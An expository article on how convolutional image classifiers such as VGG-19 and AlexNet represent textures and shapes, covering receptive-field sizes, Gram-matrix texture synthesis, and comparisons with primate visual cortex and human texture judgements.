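# How image classifiers represent textures and shapes at different scales and levels of complexity

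## Texture, shape, scale and complexity in a convolutional classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "teapot", "tabby cat" or "honeycomb". The classifiers whose inner workings researchers have studied most thoroughly are convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are millions of numbers, until most of the labels are right. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, researchers have to work out what the network responds to. Some of it looks like surface pattern, such as fur, honeycomb cells or brickwork, and some looks like arrangement, such as an ear, a wheel or the outline of a teapot. Do the same intermediate parts of the network represent both, and do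 they still do so when the pattern is as large as the object?

### From pixels to a label

A CNN processes an image in a series of layers, most of which are based on convolution. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights, say three pixels by three, with a separate weight for the red, green and blue value of each pixel. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each value by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. It repeats this across the whole image with the same weights. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the output of filter *k* at position (*i*, *j*) as max(*w*ₖ · *x*ᵢⱼ, 0), where *w*ₖ is the filter's weights and *x*ᵢⱼ is the input patch centred on that position.

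The output is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. One learned filter applied at every position is a channel, and a unit is that filter at a single position. A layer has many channels, and each filter in the next layer takes all of them as input, just as the first layer's filters take the image's three colours. Since a filter's weights are the same at every position, shifting a cat to the left in the image mostly shifts the activations it causes to the left. The layer represents what is in the picture by which channels are active, and where it is by the positions of that activity.

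*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-19 as the deepest of a family of networks. Its regular structure makes it a convenient example. It has sixteen convolutional layers, all with 3×3 filters, arranged in five blocks; conv3_1 is the first layer of the third block. The number of channels increases from 64 in the first layer to 512 in the last. After each block, a pooling layer divides each map into 2×2 squares and keeps only the largest value in each, which halves the map's width and height. Pooling preserves the information that a feature occurred in a square, but not which of the four positions it occupied. The five pooling layers reduce a 224×224 image to 7×7 maps.

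Networks differ in how their last stage turns maps into a label, and the difference matters for shape. VGG-19 ends in three fully connected layers. The first has a separate weight for every position in every map, so a feature in the upper left can count differently from the same feature in the lower right. Lin and colleagues instead proposed global average pooling, which replaces each map with its mean and so, in their words, "sums out the spatial information". ResNet-50, a later network used in many experiments on texture and shape, averages in this way and then applies one linear classifier. For each class, the classifier multiplies every channel's mean by a weight and adds up the results, and the class with the highest total becomes the label.

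Order-blind pooling averages or sums a feature over positions, which discards where the feature occurred. A network that ends with this pooling can still recognise a teapot by the arrangement of its parts, but only if some unit before the pooling responds to that arrangement.

### How much of the image reaches a unit

A unit can only respond to an arrangement that fits inside its receptive field, the region of the image that can influence it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its size as a single sum over layers, and *Size Matters* (2021) gives the version that one can work through layer by layer:

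new size = old size + (kernel − 1) × step

The kernel is the width of the filter or pooling window. The step is the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring positions in the layer's input map. It starts at 1, and each layer whose window moves more than one position at a time multiplies it by that number of positions for the layers that follow.

In VGG-19, the receptive field starts at 1 pixel wide. The first 3×3 layer increases it to 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, the second to 5, and the pooling layer, with a window of 2, to 5 + 1 × 1 = 6. Pooling also doubles the step, so each 3×3 layer in the second block adds 4 pixels instead of 2.

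| Part of VGG-19 | Step | Added per layer | Receptive field after each layer, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 to conv1_2 | 1 | 2 | 3, 5 |
| pooling | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| conv2_1 to conv2_2 | 2 | 4 | 10, 14 |
| pooling | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| conv3_1 to conv3_4 | 4 | 8 | 24, 32, 40, 48 |
| pooling | 4 | 4 | 52 |
| conv4_1 to conv4_4 | 8 | 16 | 68, 84, 100, 116 |
| pooling | 8 | 8 | 124 |
| conv5_1 to conv5_4 | 16 | 32 | 156, 188, 220, 252 |

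*Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) lists the same sizes for VGG-16 up to and including conv3_3. The two networks differ after that layer because VGG-19 has an extra layer in each of its last three blocks.

The input is 224 pixels wide. A unit's receptive field spans about a tenth of that width in conv3_1, about a fifth in conv3_4, and more than the full width in conv5_4. How much of the image a conv5_4 unit covers still depends on its position. Each conv5_4 channel has 14×14 units, and only the middle four have fields that cover the entire image. A corner unit's field reaches 134 pixels in from each of its two edges, and the rest falls on the blank padding around the image.

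These figures are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence of pixels on a unit follows a roughly Gaussian curve and that the region with real influence fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. Araujo and colleagues explain that a pixel near the centre has more influence because it reaches the unit by many more paths through the layers than a pixel at the rim. Luo and colleagues use "effective receptive field" only for this smaller region, while Simonyan and Zisserman use it for the theoretical limit. The gap can be wider still in ResNet-50, because some of its connections skip layers while the theoretical field is that of the longest path. That field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image.

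The calculation can rule out some responses, such as a conv3_1 unit responding to the outline of a teapot that fills the frame. Only experiments on the trained network can determine whether a conv5_4 unit responds to that outline.

### What may be moved

People usually think of texture as fine detail, and some scientists do too. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte described texture as "shape at a fine scale". That description helps in thinking about why networks pick up texture so easily, but it is a poor definition here. It would make a cat's ear a texture once the cat is far enough away. It would also rule out large textures by definition, which would settle the question about large patterns without an experiment.

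A better way to tell texture from shape is to rearrange the parts. A texture stays the same kind of pattern when its elements move about, so statistics that leave out position can describe it. If you cut tufts out of a photograph of a dog's flank, shuffle them and paste them back, the result still looks like fur. A shape depends on the relative positions of its parts, so shuffling a teapot's spout, lid and handle destroys the teapot's shape.

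Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, use much the same idea. They define a texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, meaning that the statistics are the same throughout the region. They define an object's shape as the set of contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including contours inside the silhouette. By this definition of texture, a region showing many bottles side by side is a texture, but it stops being one if the image is zoomed in until a single bottle fills the frame. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, use a broader definition that includes natural textures, small repeating units and surface noise, with fog and motion blur among the examples. Results about "texture" from different papers therefore may not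 concern the same property.

Hermann and colleagues also use a figure that shows why size can't distinguish texture from shape. The psychologist David Navon drew large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. If the S's are scattered, the H disappears but a field of S's remains. Moving the strokes within each S would destroy the S's too. The drawing therefore contains a texture, a small shape and a large shape, and the letters that form them differ only in size and identity.

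With size and movability as separate questions, there are four cases:

| | The elements may move | The elements must stay in place |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | Small-scale texture: the fur on a dog's back | Local shape: a cat's ear |
| **Large** | Large-scale texture: a giraffe's coat in close-up, each patch a quarter of the frame wide | Global shape: a teapot's body, spout and handle |

A giraffe's patches are harder to identify as a texture than fur is. Fur repeats hundreds of times in a photograph, so a single picture makes it obvious that no particular tuft has to be where it is. Only a dozen or so of the giraffe's patches fit in the frame, so one picture gives hardly any evidence that their layout is accidental. A network would have to learn that from many giraffes, whose patches all fall differently. A texture can also be large because its fine elements are linked over a distance,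 as in the grain of a wooden plank. The fibres can move a little, but the flow of the grain has to be preserved.

### Large and simple, small and complex

A feature's complexity is the amount of computation needed to extract it from the image, which is easy to confuse with its size. A patch of blue sky can fill half the frame, but detecting it takes little more than averaging the blue values. An eye only twenty pixels wide is more complex because it has several parts in a specific arrangement, with a dark disc inside a paler ring, a lid above and a highlight to one side.

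Network designers can change the size of the receptive field and the number of stages of computation separately. A 1×1 filter combines the channels at a single position, so it adds a stage of computation but, by the receptive-field rule, adds (1 − 1) × step = 0 to the receptive field. When Simonyan and Zisserman inserted three 1×1 layers into a network with thirteen weight layers, the share of images whose first-choice label was wrong fell from 28.7% to 28.1%. With 3×3 filters in those three layers, it fell to 27.0%. More computation on the same region therefore helped a little, and a larger receptive field seems to have helped more, although some of the gain may come from the extra weights in the 3×3 layers. Simonyan and Zisserman also replaced each pair of 3×3 layers with one 5×5 layer, which covers the same region in one stage instead of two, and the error was 7% higher.

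In an ordinary network such as VGG-19, the complexity and size of features tend to rise together with depth, because every convolutional layer adds a stage of computation and also widens the receptive field, by 2 pixels in the first block and by 32 in the fifth. An early layer has too small a field for a large pattern and too few stages for a complicated one, but a late layer can represent either a small complex feature or a large simple one, since a unit may ignore most of its field. Finding a kind of feature only in late layers therefore doesn't by itself show whether the feature needed the larger field or the additional computation.

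### Three possible answers

When an image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, CNNs trained on ImageNet mostly classify it by texture. This is the main evidence Geirhos and colleagues give for the texture hypothesis, that object textures matter more than global shapes to a CNN's recognition of objects. For some years the usual account was what they call the shape hypothesis, in which a CNN combines edges into curves, curves into wheels and windows, and those into cars. They find this account in well-known 2015 reviews by Kriegeskorte and by Yann LeCun and colleagues. Hermann and colleagues later trained CNNs to classify the conflicting images by shape and found that the networks learned shape at least as easily as texture, which suggests that the preference for texture comes from ImageNet training rather than the architecture.

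That dispute is mostly about which evidence influences the network's choice of label. A network could represent shapes in detail but give them little weight in the final decision, so it is a separate question what the intermediate units respond to. There are three candidate answers.

Perhaps the same units represent both textures and shapes. A unit that responds to a bottle would contribute to a shape if later layers use the position where it fired, and to a texture if they add up its activity over all positions. Disabling such units should then impair recognition of both. This explanation works well for small features, because a conv3_1 channel in VGG-19 has 56×56 positions, each with a field of 24 pixels, and so can record where small features are. It is harder to see how it works for large features. In conv5_4, the fields of neighbouring units share 236 of their 252 pixels, so nearly all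 of a large pattern's layout falls within the field of a single unit. That unit's response either changes when the pattern is rearranged or stays the same, and if it stays the same, later layers cannot recover the difference from it.

Alternatively, different units may represent textures and shapes. Texture units would respond similarly however the features in their receptive fields were arranged, while shape units would respond only to one arrangement. Disabling one group should then have little effect on the other.

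Units may instead lie along a continuum from texture detectors to shape detectors, with every degree of tolerance in between. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) describes VGG-19 this way. It also reports far fewer texture detectors in the early layers of ResNet-50, so the mix depends on the architecture. The VGG-19 analysis stops at conv3_4, where the receptive field is 48 pixels wide, which leaves open whether the continuum extends to larger patterns such as giraffe coats and whole teapots.

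The choice between these answers matters to anyone who interprets a classifier's internal features. Researchers often name part of a network by generating an image that activates it as strongly as possible and looking at the result. They often do this for a whole channel at once, but Cadena and colleagues point out that the image must then activate the same filter at every position simultaneously, so any particular arrangement tends to become a repeating pattern. One of their units responded most strongly to a circular form at the top right of its receptive field with rays running down to the left. The image generated to excite that filter everywhere looked like a field of slanted edges, and someone who saw only that image would have labeled the unit a texture detector. If the same units do help represent both textures and shapes, even an accurate picture of what activates one unit is not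 enough to name it, because its role depends on whether later layers use its position.

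## Textures rebuilt from a network's features

If a feature contributes to a texture whenever later layers ignore its position, a layer's activations should still describe texture after all position information is removed. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) tested this with VGG-19 in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. They discarded the positions, kept a set of statistics, and generated new images with the same statistics as the original. The statistics must capture any property that the new images reliably share with the original, and they don't capture properties that come out scrambled.

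Researchers had described textures with statistics long before CNNs. Béla Julesz, who studied human vision, conjectured in 1962 that the joint statistics of an image's pixels could fully specify a texture. In 2000 Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli built a much better model from hand-picked statistics of the outputs of oriented filters, and neuroscientists still use the textures it generates. Gatys and colleagues kept the general approach but took their filters from a network trained to recognise objects and needed only one kind of statistic. Their method later became the basis of style transfer, which other researchers use to make test images that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

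### Recording an image without its layout

The statistic is the Gram matrix, a table with one row and one column for each channel in a layer. To fill in the entry for channels *i* and *j*, one multiplies their activations at each position and adds up the products over all positions:

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ *F*ⱼₖ

Here *F*ᵢₖ is the activation of channel *i* at position *k*. For example, a layer might have two channels and four positions in a row. Channel A responds to dark stripes, with activations (1, 0, 1, 0), and channel B responds to light stripes, with activations (0, 1, 0, 1). Multiplying A by itself at each position and adding the results gives 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. Doing the same with A and B gives 0, because the two channels are never active at the same position.

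| Arrangement | Channel A | Channel B | A with A | A with B | B with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Same shuffle in both channels | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only channel B moved | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Swapping the second and third positions in both channels turns the stripes into one dark block and one light block, but the Gram matrix stays the same because the sum contains the same four products in a different order. Moving channel B alone does change the matrix, because the two channels are then active at the same positions. A Gram matrix therefore measures how active each channel is overall and which channels are active together, but not where they are active.

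To synthesise a texture, Gatys and colleagues went through four steps:

1. Run the source image through VGG-19 and compute the Gram matrices of the chosen layers.
2. Run an image of random noise through the same network and compute its Gram matrices.
3. Add up the squared differences between the two sets of matrices, which gives a single number for the mismatch.
4. Work out how a small change to each pixel of the noise image would affect that number, adjust all the pixels to reduce it, and repeat.

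The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Different starting noise gives a different final image, so one source can yield any number of new samples.

The Gram matrix entries for pairs of different channels keep neighbouring features together. In *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation*, Berger and Memisevic (2016) synthesized textures using only the diagonal of each Gram matrix, which contains each channel's product with itself. Distinct parts of the source merged in the results. Including the pairs made the local structure much more coherent.

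### How deeper layers add larger structure

Gatys and colleagues matched progressively more of VGG-19's layers. With conv1_1 alone, the result was little more than noise with roughly the right mix of fine and coarse variation. When they matched all layers up to the fourth pooling layer, they judged the synthetic textures almost indistinguishable from the originals. Each stage correctly reproduced structure at a larger scale, consistent with the receptive field growing from 3 pixels in conv1_1 to 124 after the fourth pooling layer. Adding later layers did not improve the textures further.

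They also used a photograph of an object as the source. The result was a jumble of intact pieces of the object, and matching more layers made the pieces larger.

This experiment explains why a large-scale texture draws on the layers that also represent object parts. If each patch of a giraffe's coat is 100 pixels wide, a unit in the third pooling layer, whose receptive field is 52 pixels wide, can respond to a piece of one patch's border. A unit that responds to the whole patch has to be in the fourth block or later, as does a unit that responds to a whole ear or wheel of the same size. The Gram matrices of the fourth block can therefore represent the patches of a giraffe's coat or the parts of an object, depending on the source image.

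The fourth block has 512 channels, and the coat could depend mostly on one group of them and the object parts on another. Synthesis matches all the channels at once, so it can't show whether the coat and the object parts depend on the same ones.

The number of statistics is another reason for caution. Using every layer up to the fourth pooling layer means matching about 852,000 numbers, while a 224×224 colour image has only 150,528 pixel values. With that many constraints, a good match could in principle force the new image to be a copy. However, Gatys and colleagues found that most of the numbers were redundant. One layer per scale gave nearly the same quality with about 177,000 numbers, compression to about 10,000 had little visible effect, and even the 1,024 channel averages alone produced interesting textures.

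Although the Gram matrix sums over positions, it keeps any information about position that the features themselves express. One source image had a small yellow box in its lower left corner, and the box kept appearing near that corner in the synthetic versions. Gatys and colleagues traced this to channels, from conv3_1 onwards, that are active only along the edges of the image, probably because of the blank padding around it. If a box channel and an edge channel are active together, the Gram matrix records that the box is near an edge.

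### Brick walls, symmetry and a face

The method fails on very regular patterns such as brick walls, where it reproduces the bricks but not their regular arrangement. These patterns are hard to classify as either texture or shape, because the whole wall can shift sideways and remain the same kind of pattern, but moving a single brick breaks the rows.

Berger and Memisevic's explanation is that a Gram matrix compares channels only at the same position. To represent the fixed distance between bricks, a layer would need a separate channel for each feature at each displacement, and no layer has that many. They fixed this by multiplying each feature map by a shifted copy of each of the others. In the stripes example, this means multiplying channel A at each position by channel B one position to the right. The original arrangement gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and the shuffled one gives 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so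 the two no longer give the same result.

The useful shift depends on the pattern. For one brick wall synthesized using only the second pooling layer, shifts of 4 or 8 positions (16 or 32 pixels) worked well, while shifts of 16 or 32 positions skipped past the neighbouring bricks. Berger and Memisevic therefore used a wide range of horizontal and vertical shifts for every texture, from 2 to 64 positions in the earliest pooling layer, and synthesis took roughly 80% longer. To reproduce symmetry, they flipped one map left to right or top to bottom before multiplying, and objects that were symmetric in the source were then symmetric in the result.

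The clearest example of the relation between texture and shape is a photograph of an actor's face. With ordinary Gram matrices, the rebuilt image lost the layout of the face. With the shifted products, the eyes lined up and resembled each other, the hair sat above the forehead, and the chin came below the mouth. The network and its features were the same in both cases, and only the statistics computed from them differed. This is good evidence that features that produce a texture when their positions are ignored can produce a shape when their relative positions are kept. It does not show that VGG-19's own later layers combine the features in this way.

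Berger and Memisevic also matched ordinary Gram matrices up to the fifth pooling layer, whose units have theoretical receptive fields as large as the entire 264-pixel image. If those units responded only to one arrangement of a large pattern, matching them should have restored the arrangement, but the result remained mostly unstructured. The units may tolerate a great deal of rearrangement, which would make them more like texture detectors than shape detectors. But the region with real influence on a unit is also much smaller than the theoretical field, so the units may never have responded to the whole arrangement. It is also possible that the right image existed and the search didn't find it.

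### Textures from random filters

Evidence for a failed search comes from an experiment with a different aim. Gatys and colleagues had found that VGG-19 with random weights produced no convincing textures, and they concluded that learned features were crucial. In *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016) suspected that the search had stopped early, which can happen when the mismatch and its gradients are small numbers. They multiplied both by ten million and tried again with a network that had a single layer of random, untrained filters.

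In a comparison on twenty textures, the best random network often rivalled the trained VGG-19 and sometimes produced better-looking images, especially of brick walls and grids. For some grid patterns, its images matched VGG-19's Gram matrices more closely than the images Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues had optimised to match them, so the search through VGG-19 had missed a better solution. For a few other regular patterns, the random network's images looked clearly better but did not match the Gram matrices more closely, which supports Berger and Memisevic's view that the statistics themselves omit something. The VGG-19 method is probably limited by both its search and its statistics.

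Some of the single layer's filters were only 11 pixels wide, yet the synthetic textures contained structure on a much larger scale. To explain this, Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues point to the overlap between neighbouring windows. Two adjacent 11-pixel windows share ten columns of pixels, so the content of one restricts what can appear in the next. A texture can therefore have larger structure than any feature used to describe it, and large structure in a synthetic image doesn't prove that any unit responds to that structure as a whole.

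Larger filters helped. With 1,024 random filters in each case, a mixture of widths from 3 to 55 pixels clearly outperformed filters that were all 11 pixels wide. A 55-pixel filter in a single layer covers a large region with only one stage of computation, so large-scale textures seem to need large receptive fields, or at least benefit from them, without needing complex features. VGG-19 combines large receptive fields with complex features only because of its architecture, which may be a big part of why it represents large textures and object parts in the same layers.

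Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues judged quality by eye and by the VGG-19 mismatch, without a formal test on observers. Their samples also varied less than VGG-19's, and samples that are close to copies of the source will look good next to it. In unpublished trials with deeper random networks, they sometimes reproduced the source exactly. Still, random filters can produce convincing textures because the Gram matrix captures much of a texture whatever the features are. Successful synthesis is therefore weak evidence of what training has taught a network.

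### Recognising objects from Gram matrices

Gatys and colleagues' other experiment depends much more on training. They computed Gram matrices for the ImageNet training photographs and trained a linear classifier to identify the object from one layer's matrix. Accuracy rose from layer to layer. With the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer, the correct label was among the classifier's top five predictions for 87.7% of the validation images, compared with 88.6% for the full VGG-19.

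VGG-19 loses less than one percentage point of accuracy when positions are discarded. Gatys and colleagues concluded that object identity can be read out independently of the spatial information in the maps. This does not show that VGG-19 hardly uses shape, because the features themselves may already contain a great deal of spatial information. By the receptive-field rule, a unit in the last pooling layer has a field 268 pixels wide, which is larger than the image. If a channel there responded only to a teapot with its parts in the right arrangement, its activity would remain in the Gram matrix after every position had been discarded, and the classifier could still recognise teapots by their shape.

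The result is more informative about the full network. VGG-19's fully connected layers weight each position separately, so they could make heavy use of layout, but apparently they gain very little from it. Either the convolutional layers have already captured most of the arrangement that matters to the label, or the network recognises most ImageNet objects from parts and surfaces, largely regardless of how they are arranged. Researchers can distinguish these two cases by limiting a network to small patches of the image, but not from a Gram matrix of the last layer.

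In *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces*, human observers performed at chance when they tried to identify objects from synthetic images that matched the originals in a large set of texture statistics. This result is only loosely comparable to the Gram classifier's, because the statistics came from hand-designed filters rather than a CNN. The observers also had to recognise scrambled pictures, whereas the classifier was trained and tested on statistics from intact photographs.

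### Texture sensitivity in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have shown similar synthetic images to animals and people, which lets researchers compare how networks and brains respond to texture. The clearest effect appears early in the visual pathway, in V2, the second visual area of the cortex. Neurons there respond more to natural-looking textures than to noise with the same energy at each spatial frequency. Neurons in V1, the first area, respond almost equally to both on average.

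Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz ran the same comparison on AlexNet, an earlier and shallower CNN than VGG-19, in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018). They used fifteen kinds of texture from the experiments on macaque monkeys, with fifteen texture images and fifteen noise images of each. For every unit they calculated a modulation index, the response to texture minus the response to noise, divided by the sum of the two. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to texture and noise, and 1 for a unit that responds only to texture.

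| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque cortex (V1, V2) | about 0.00 | about 0.12 |
| AlexNet, trained | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| AlexNet, only layer 2 random | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| AlexNet, both layers random | −0.02 | 0.01 |

The trained network thus resembles the cortex in having little sensitivity to texture at the first stage and clearly more at the second. Training matters for this sensitivity, whereas texture synthesis can work with random filters. The two results are compatible because a random layer's Gram matrix can describe a texture well even when the layer's individual units respond no more strongly to texture than to noise.

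Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2020) examined the steps within the second layer in *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2*. The match with V2 emerges after rectification, which replaces negative values with zero, and improves after pooling. It improves a little more in higher layers.

AlexNet matches V2 less closely than the averages suggest. The textures that produced the strongest effects in AlexNet were not the ones that produced the strongest effects in V2. Laskar and colleagues got a close fit by searching the second layer for the 103 units that best reproduced the averages of 103 recorded neurons. Being able to choose 103 units to match only fifteen numbers makes a close fit easier to get, but it can't fully explain the result, because the same kind of search failed in the first layer. Object recognition may also not be the best training for producing V2-like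 features. In *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, a network trained one layer at a time predicted most of the 103 neurons better than a conventionally trained AlexNet did.

Object recognition depends on later areas of the cortex. Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) found, in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, that the regions that respond selectively to categories of objects do not distinguish a real object from a synthetic image with similar features in a scrambled arrangement. They described the representation in these regions as texture-like. This is surprising because people notice immediately when the parts of an object are out of place. Jagadeesh (2022) argues in his thesis, *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, that the visual cortex supplies a set of complex features, and that attention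 and the task at hand determine which of them a person selects and integrates. On this account, the brain has something like Gatys and colleagues' description of the object available and adds the arrangement somewhere else.

Recordings from monkeys also suggest a bias toward texture. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the object pathway, in macaques viewing new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. Neurons there responded to both shape and texture, but the researchers could decode texture more accurately. In a matching task based on the neural responses, an image was usually paired with the one that shared its texture rather than the one that shared its shape. This preference was about as strong as in artificial networks.

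Both findings complicate the common contrast between people, who classify images by shape, and CNNs, which classify them by texture. That contrast concerns their final answers. If the inferior temporal cortex also groups images by texture, the human preference for shape may arise in a later stage that a standard classifier lacks.

In *The role of textural statistics vs. outer contours*, Long and Konkle (2018) asked which features of AlexNet make it a good predictor of human brain activity. They made three altered versions of 120 pictures of animals and objects: a silhouette, a phase-scrambled version that looks like cloudy noise, and a "texform", a synthetic image that keeps the texture and some coarse form but that most people can't name. AlexNet's responses to the original pictures predicted activity in object-selective cortex, and Long and Konkle measured how much of this predictive success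 each altered version could account for. Texforms accounted for a substantial part. Silhouettes accounted for little in the early layers and for more than the phase-scrambled images only in the last layer, although people could recognise many of the silhouettes.

Two aspects of this comparison may exaggerate the role of texture. Texforms also contain coarse form, so some of their success may be due to shape. Long and Konkle also summed each filter's activity over the whole image before making any comparisons. That sum discards the positions of edges, which hold much of a silhouette's information, so the method captures little about an outline until some unit responds to a large part of it at once. The late rise of silhouettes is therefore to be expected. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) nevertheless also attributes the match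 between networks and human vision to texture, and notes that better object recognition doesn't reliably make a network better at predicting neural responses.

### Comparisons with human judgements of texture

Two studies from 2026 conclude that CNNs do not sort textures the way people do, although a good match with the cortex would suggest that they do. Both results are weaker than they first appear.

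de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, examined twelve CNNs trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and five ResNets. Their images were 5,640 photographs of textures in 47 classes, with labels that people had assigned, such as "striped", "blotchy" or "woven". They computed Gram matrices in five layers of each network, grouped the images into 47 clusters by the distance between their matrices, and measured how much the cluster told them about the label. Perfect agreement would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. The best layer of the best network gave about 2.7 bits, which leaves roughly as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely classes. Deeper layers did better in most of the networks.

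The second part of the study used Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates how well a network predicts primate neural activity and human object recognition. If one set of mechanisms supported both object recognition and texture perception, networks with high Brain-Scores should also have grouped the textures better. The correlations were all slightly negative, from −0.03 to −0.26, and none was significant. But with only twelve networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The selection of layers also adds some noise. For one of the networks, Inception-v3, all five layers come from the first few convolutions, which puts it at a disadvantage because depth helps in this test.

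A larger problem is that a word describes what someone sees only crudely. Zebra skin and a pinstriped shirt are both "striped", but a person sorting pictures by overall appearance might put them in different piles. Gram matrices change with colour, contrast and the width of the stripes, none of which affects the label. The clusters also depend on raw distances, so larger matrix entries count for more. A network could therefore contain all the information needed to recognise stripes and still fail this test. De Paolis and colleagues did establish that clustering the Gram matrices does not simply recover the labels, and that depth improves the results without solving the problem.

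de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, added a test on people. They started from the same photographs and made three synthetic versions of each: a coarse black-and-white pattern, a grey texture by Portilla and Simoncelli's method, and a colour texture by Gatys and colleagues' method. Fifty-one people then saw three images at a time for a fifth of a second, two of one kind and one of another, and picked the odd one out. They easily told the black-and-white patterns from the rest but had more trouble telling apart the photographs, the Portilla–Simoncelli textures and the Gatys textures. At a glance, in other words, the synthetic textures were fairly convincing.

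De Paolis and colleagues measured whether each network places the same images close together in one version as in another. A score near 1 means the two versions have the same neighbours, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. They compared VGG-19, a convolutional network, with three vision transformers (CLIP, DINO-v2 and iGPT). A vision transformer divides the image into patches or pixels and can combine information from distant ones directly, whereas a convolution combines only nearby information. In CLIP, the photographs and the two more realistic synthetic versions scored 0.9 or higher with each other, and the other transformers showed the same pattern. In VGG-19, no pair scored much above 0.1.

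Across the pairs of image types, the transformers' scores correlated strongly with how often people failed to pick the odd one out (*r* between 0.94 and 0.96). For VGG-19, *r* was 0.66 (*p* = 0.15), and de Paolis and colleagues conclude that human perception does not align with the CNN. But four kinds of image make only six pairs, and a correlation of 0.66 over six points is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. Each point also averages over which of the two kinds was the odd one out, although this affected people's accuracy.

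VGG-19's low scores could have causes other than its architecture. People saw every image in grey, while the photographs and the Gatys textures in the dataset were in colour. More importantly, de Paolis and colleagues averaged the transformers' features over the whole image but describe no such averaging for VGG-19. If VGG-19's feature maps kept their positions, a texture and its synthetic copy would look unrelated because their elements were in different places. This is likely because de Paolis and colleagues made the Gatys textures by matching their VGG-19 Gram matrices to those of the photographs. Gram matrices ignore where features occur, so by that measure each photograph and its copy are close in VGG-19 by design.

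## How much the preferred images of a single unit can vary

Researchers can test whether a unit responds to a texture, a shape or both by starting from an image that excites it and seeing how much they can change the image before the response drops. A texture unit should tolerate a shift of the whole pattern, while a shape unit may tolerate only a little bending or stretching.

### Simple and complex cells

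Neuroscientists encountered this problem in the 1960s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two kinds of cell in area V1 of the cat's visual cortex. Both respond best to a small patch of stripes with a particular orientation and width, but they differ in their response to phase, the position of the light and dark stripes within the patch. A simple cell stops responding when the stripes shift sideways so that light and dark swap places, while a complex cell keeps responding.

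A simple cell behaves much like a unit in the first layer of a CNN, with one striped filter and a cut-off at zero. Its response to stripes at phase φ is roughly max(cos φ, 0). The standard model of a complex cell takes two striped filters a quarter of a cycle apart, squares their outputs and adds them. Since cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, the total is the same at every phase. In Hubel and Wiesel's own model, a complex cell instead pools several simple cells with different preferred phases, so its response varies slightly as the stripes move. In a simulation by Cadena and colleagues, the response never fell below 80% of its maximum.

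A complex cell can respond slightly more to one phase than to the others, so a search for only the best image returns a single striped patch, just as it does for a simple cell. The result doesn't show the complex cell's most important property, its tolerance to changes in phase. Repeating the search from different random images doesn't help much. When Cadena and colleagues generated six images this way for a simulated complex cell, four of them were the same patch.

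### Searching for a varied set of images

Their solution is to generate several images together and to reward the search for making them different. The search adjusts the pixels of *n* images to maximise

*L* = Σᵢ *y*ᵢ + α Σᵢ log *P*(*x*ᵢ) + λ minᵢⱼ *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Each image *x*ᵢ is exactly as large as the unit's receptive field, so the filter fits in only one position and gives one activation. The three terms do different jobs:

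- Σᵢ *y*ᵢ adds up the unit's activations, which favours images that excite it.
- α Σᵢ log *P*(*x*ᵢ) favours images that a separate model of natural photographs rates as likely. The weight α is small and the same for every unit.
- λ minᵢⱼ *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) rewards the distance between the two most similar images in the set. Distance here means the difference between the activations that the two images cause in the preceding convolutional layer.

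Cadena and colleagues use the smallest distance because an average can be high even when the images bunch together. For example, six striped patches for a complex cell differ in phase by 108° on average whether three have one phase and three have the opposite phase, or all six are evenly spaced around the cycle. The smallest difference is 0° in the bunched set and 60° in the even one, so only the smallest distance is higher for the set that covers every phase.

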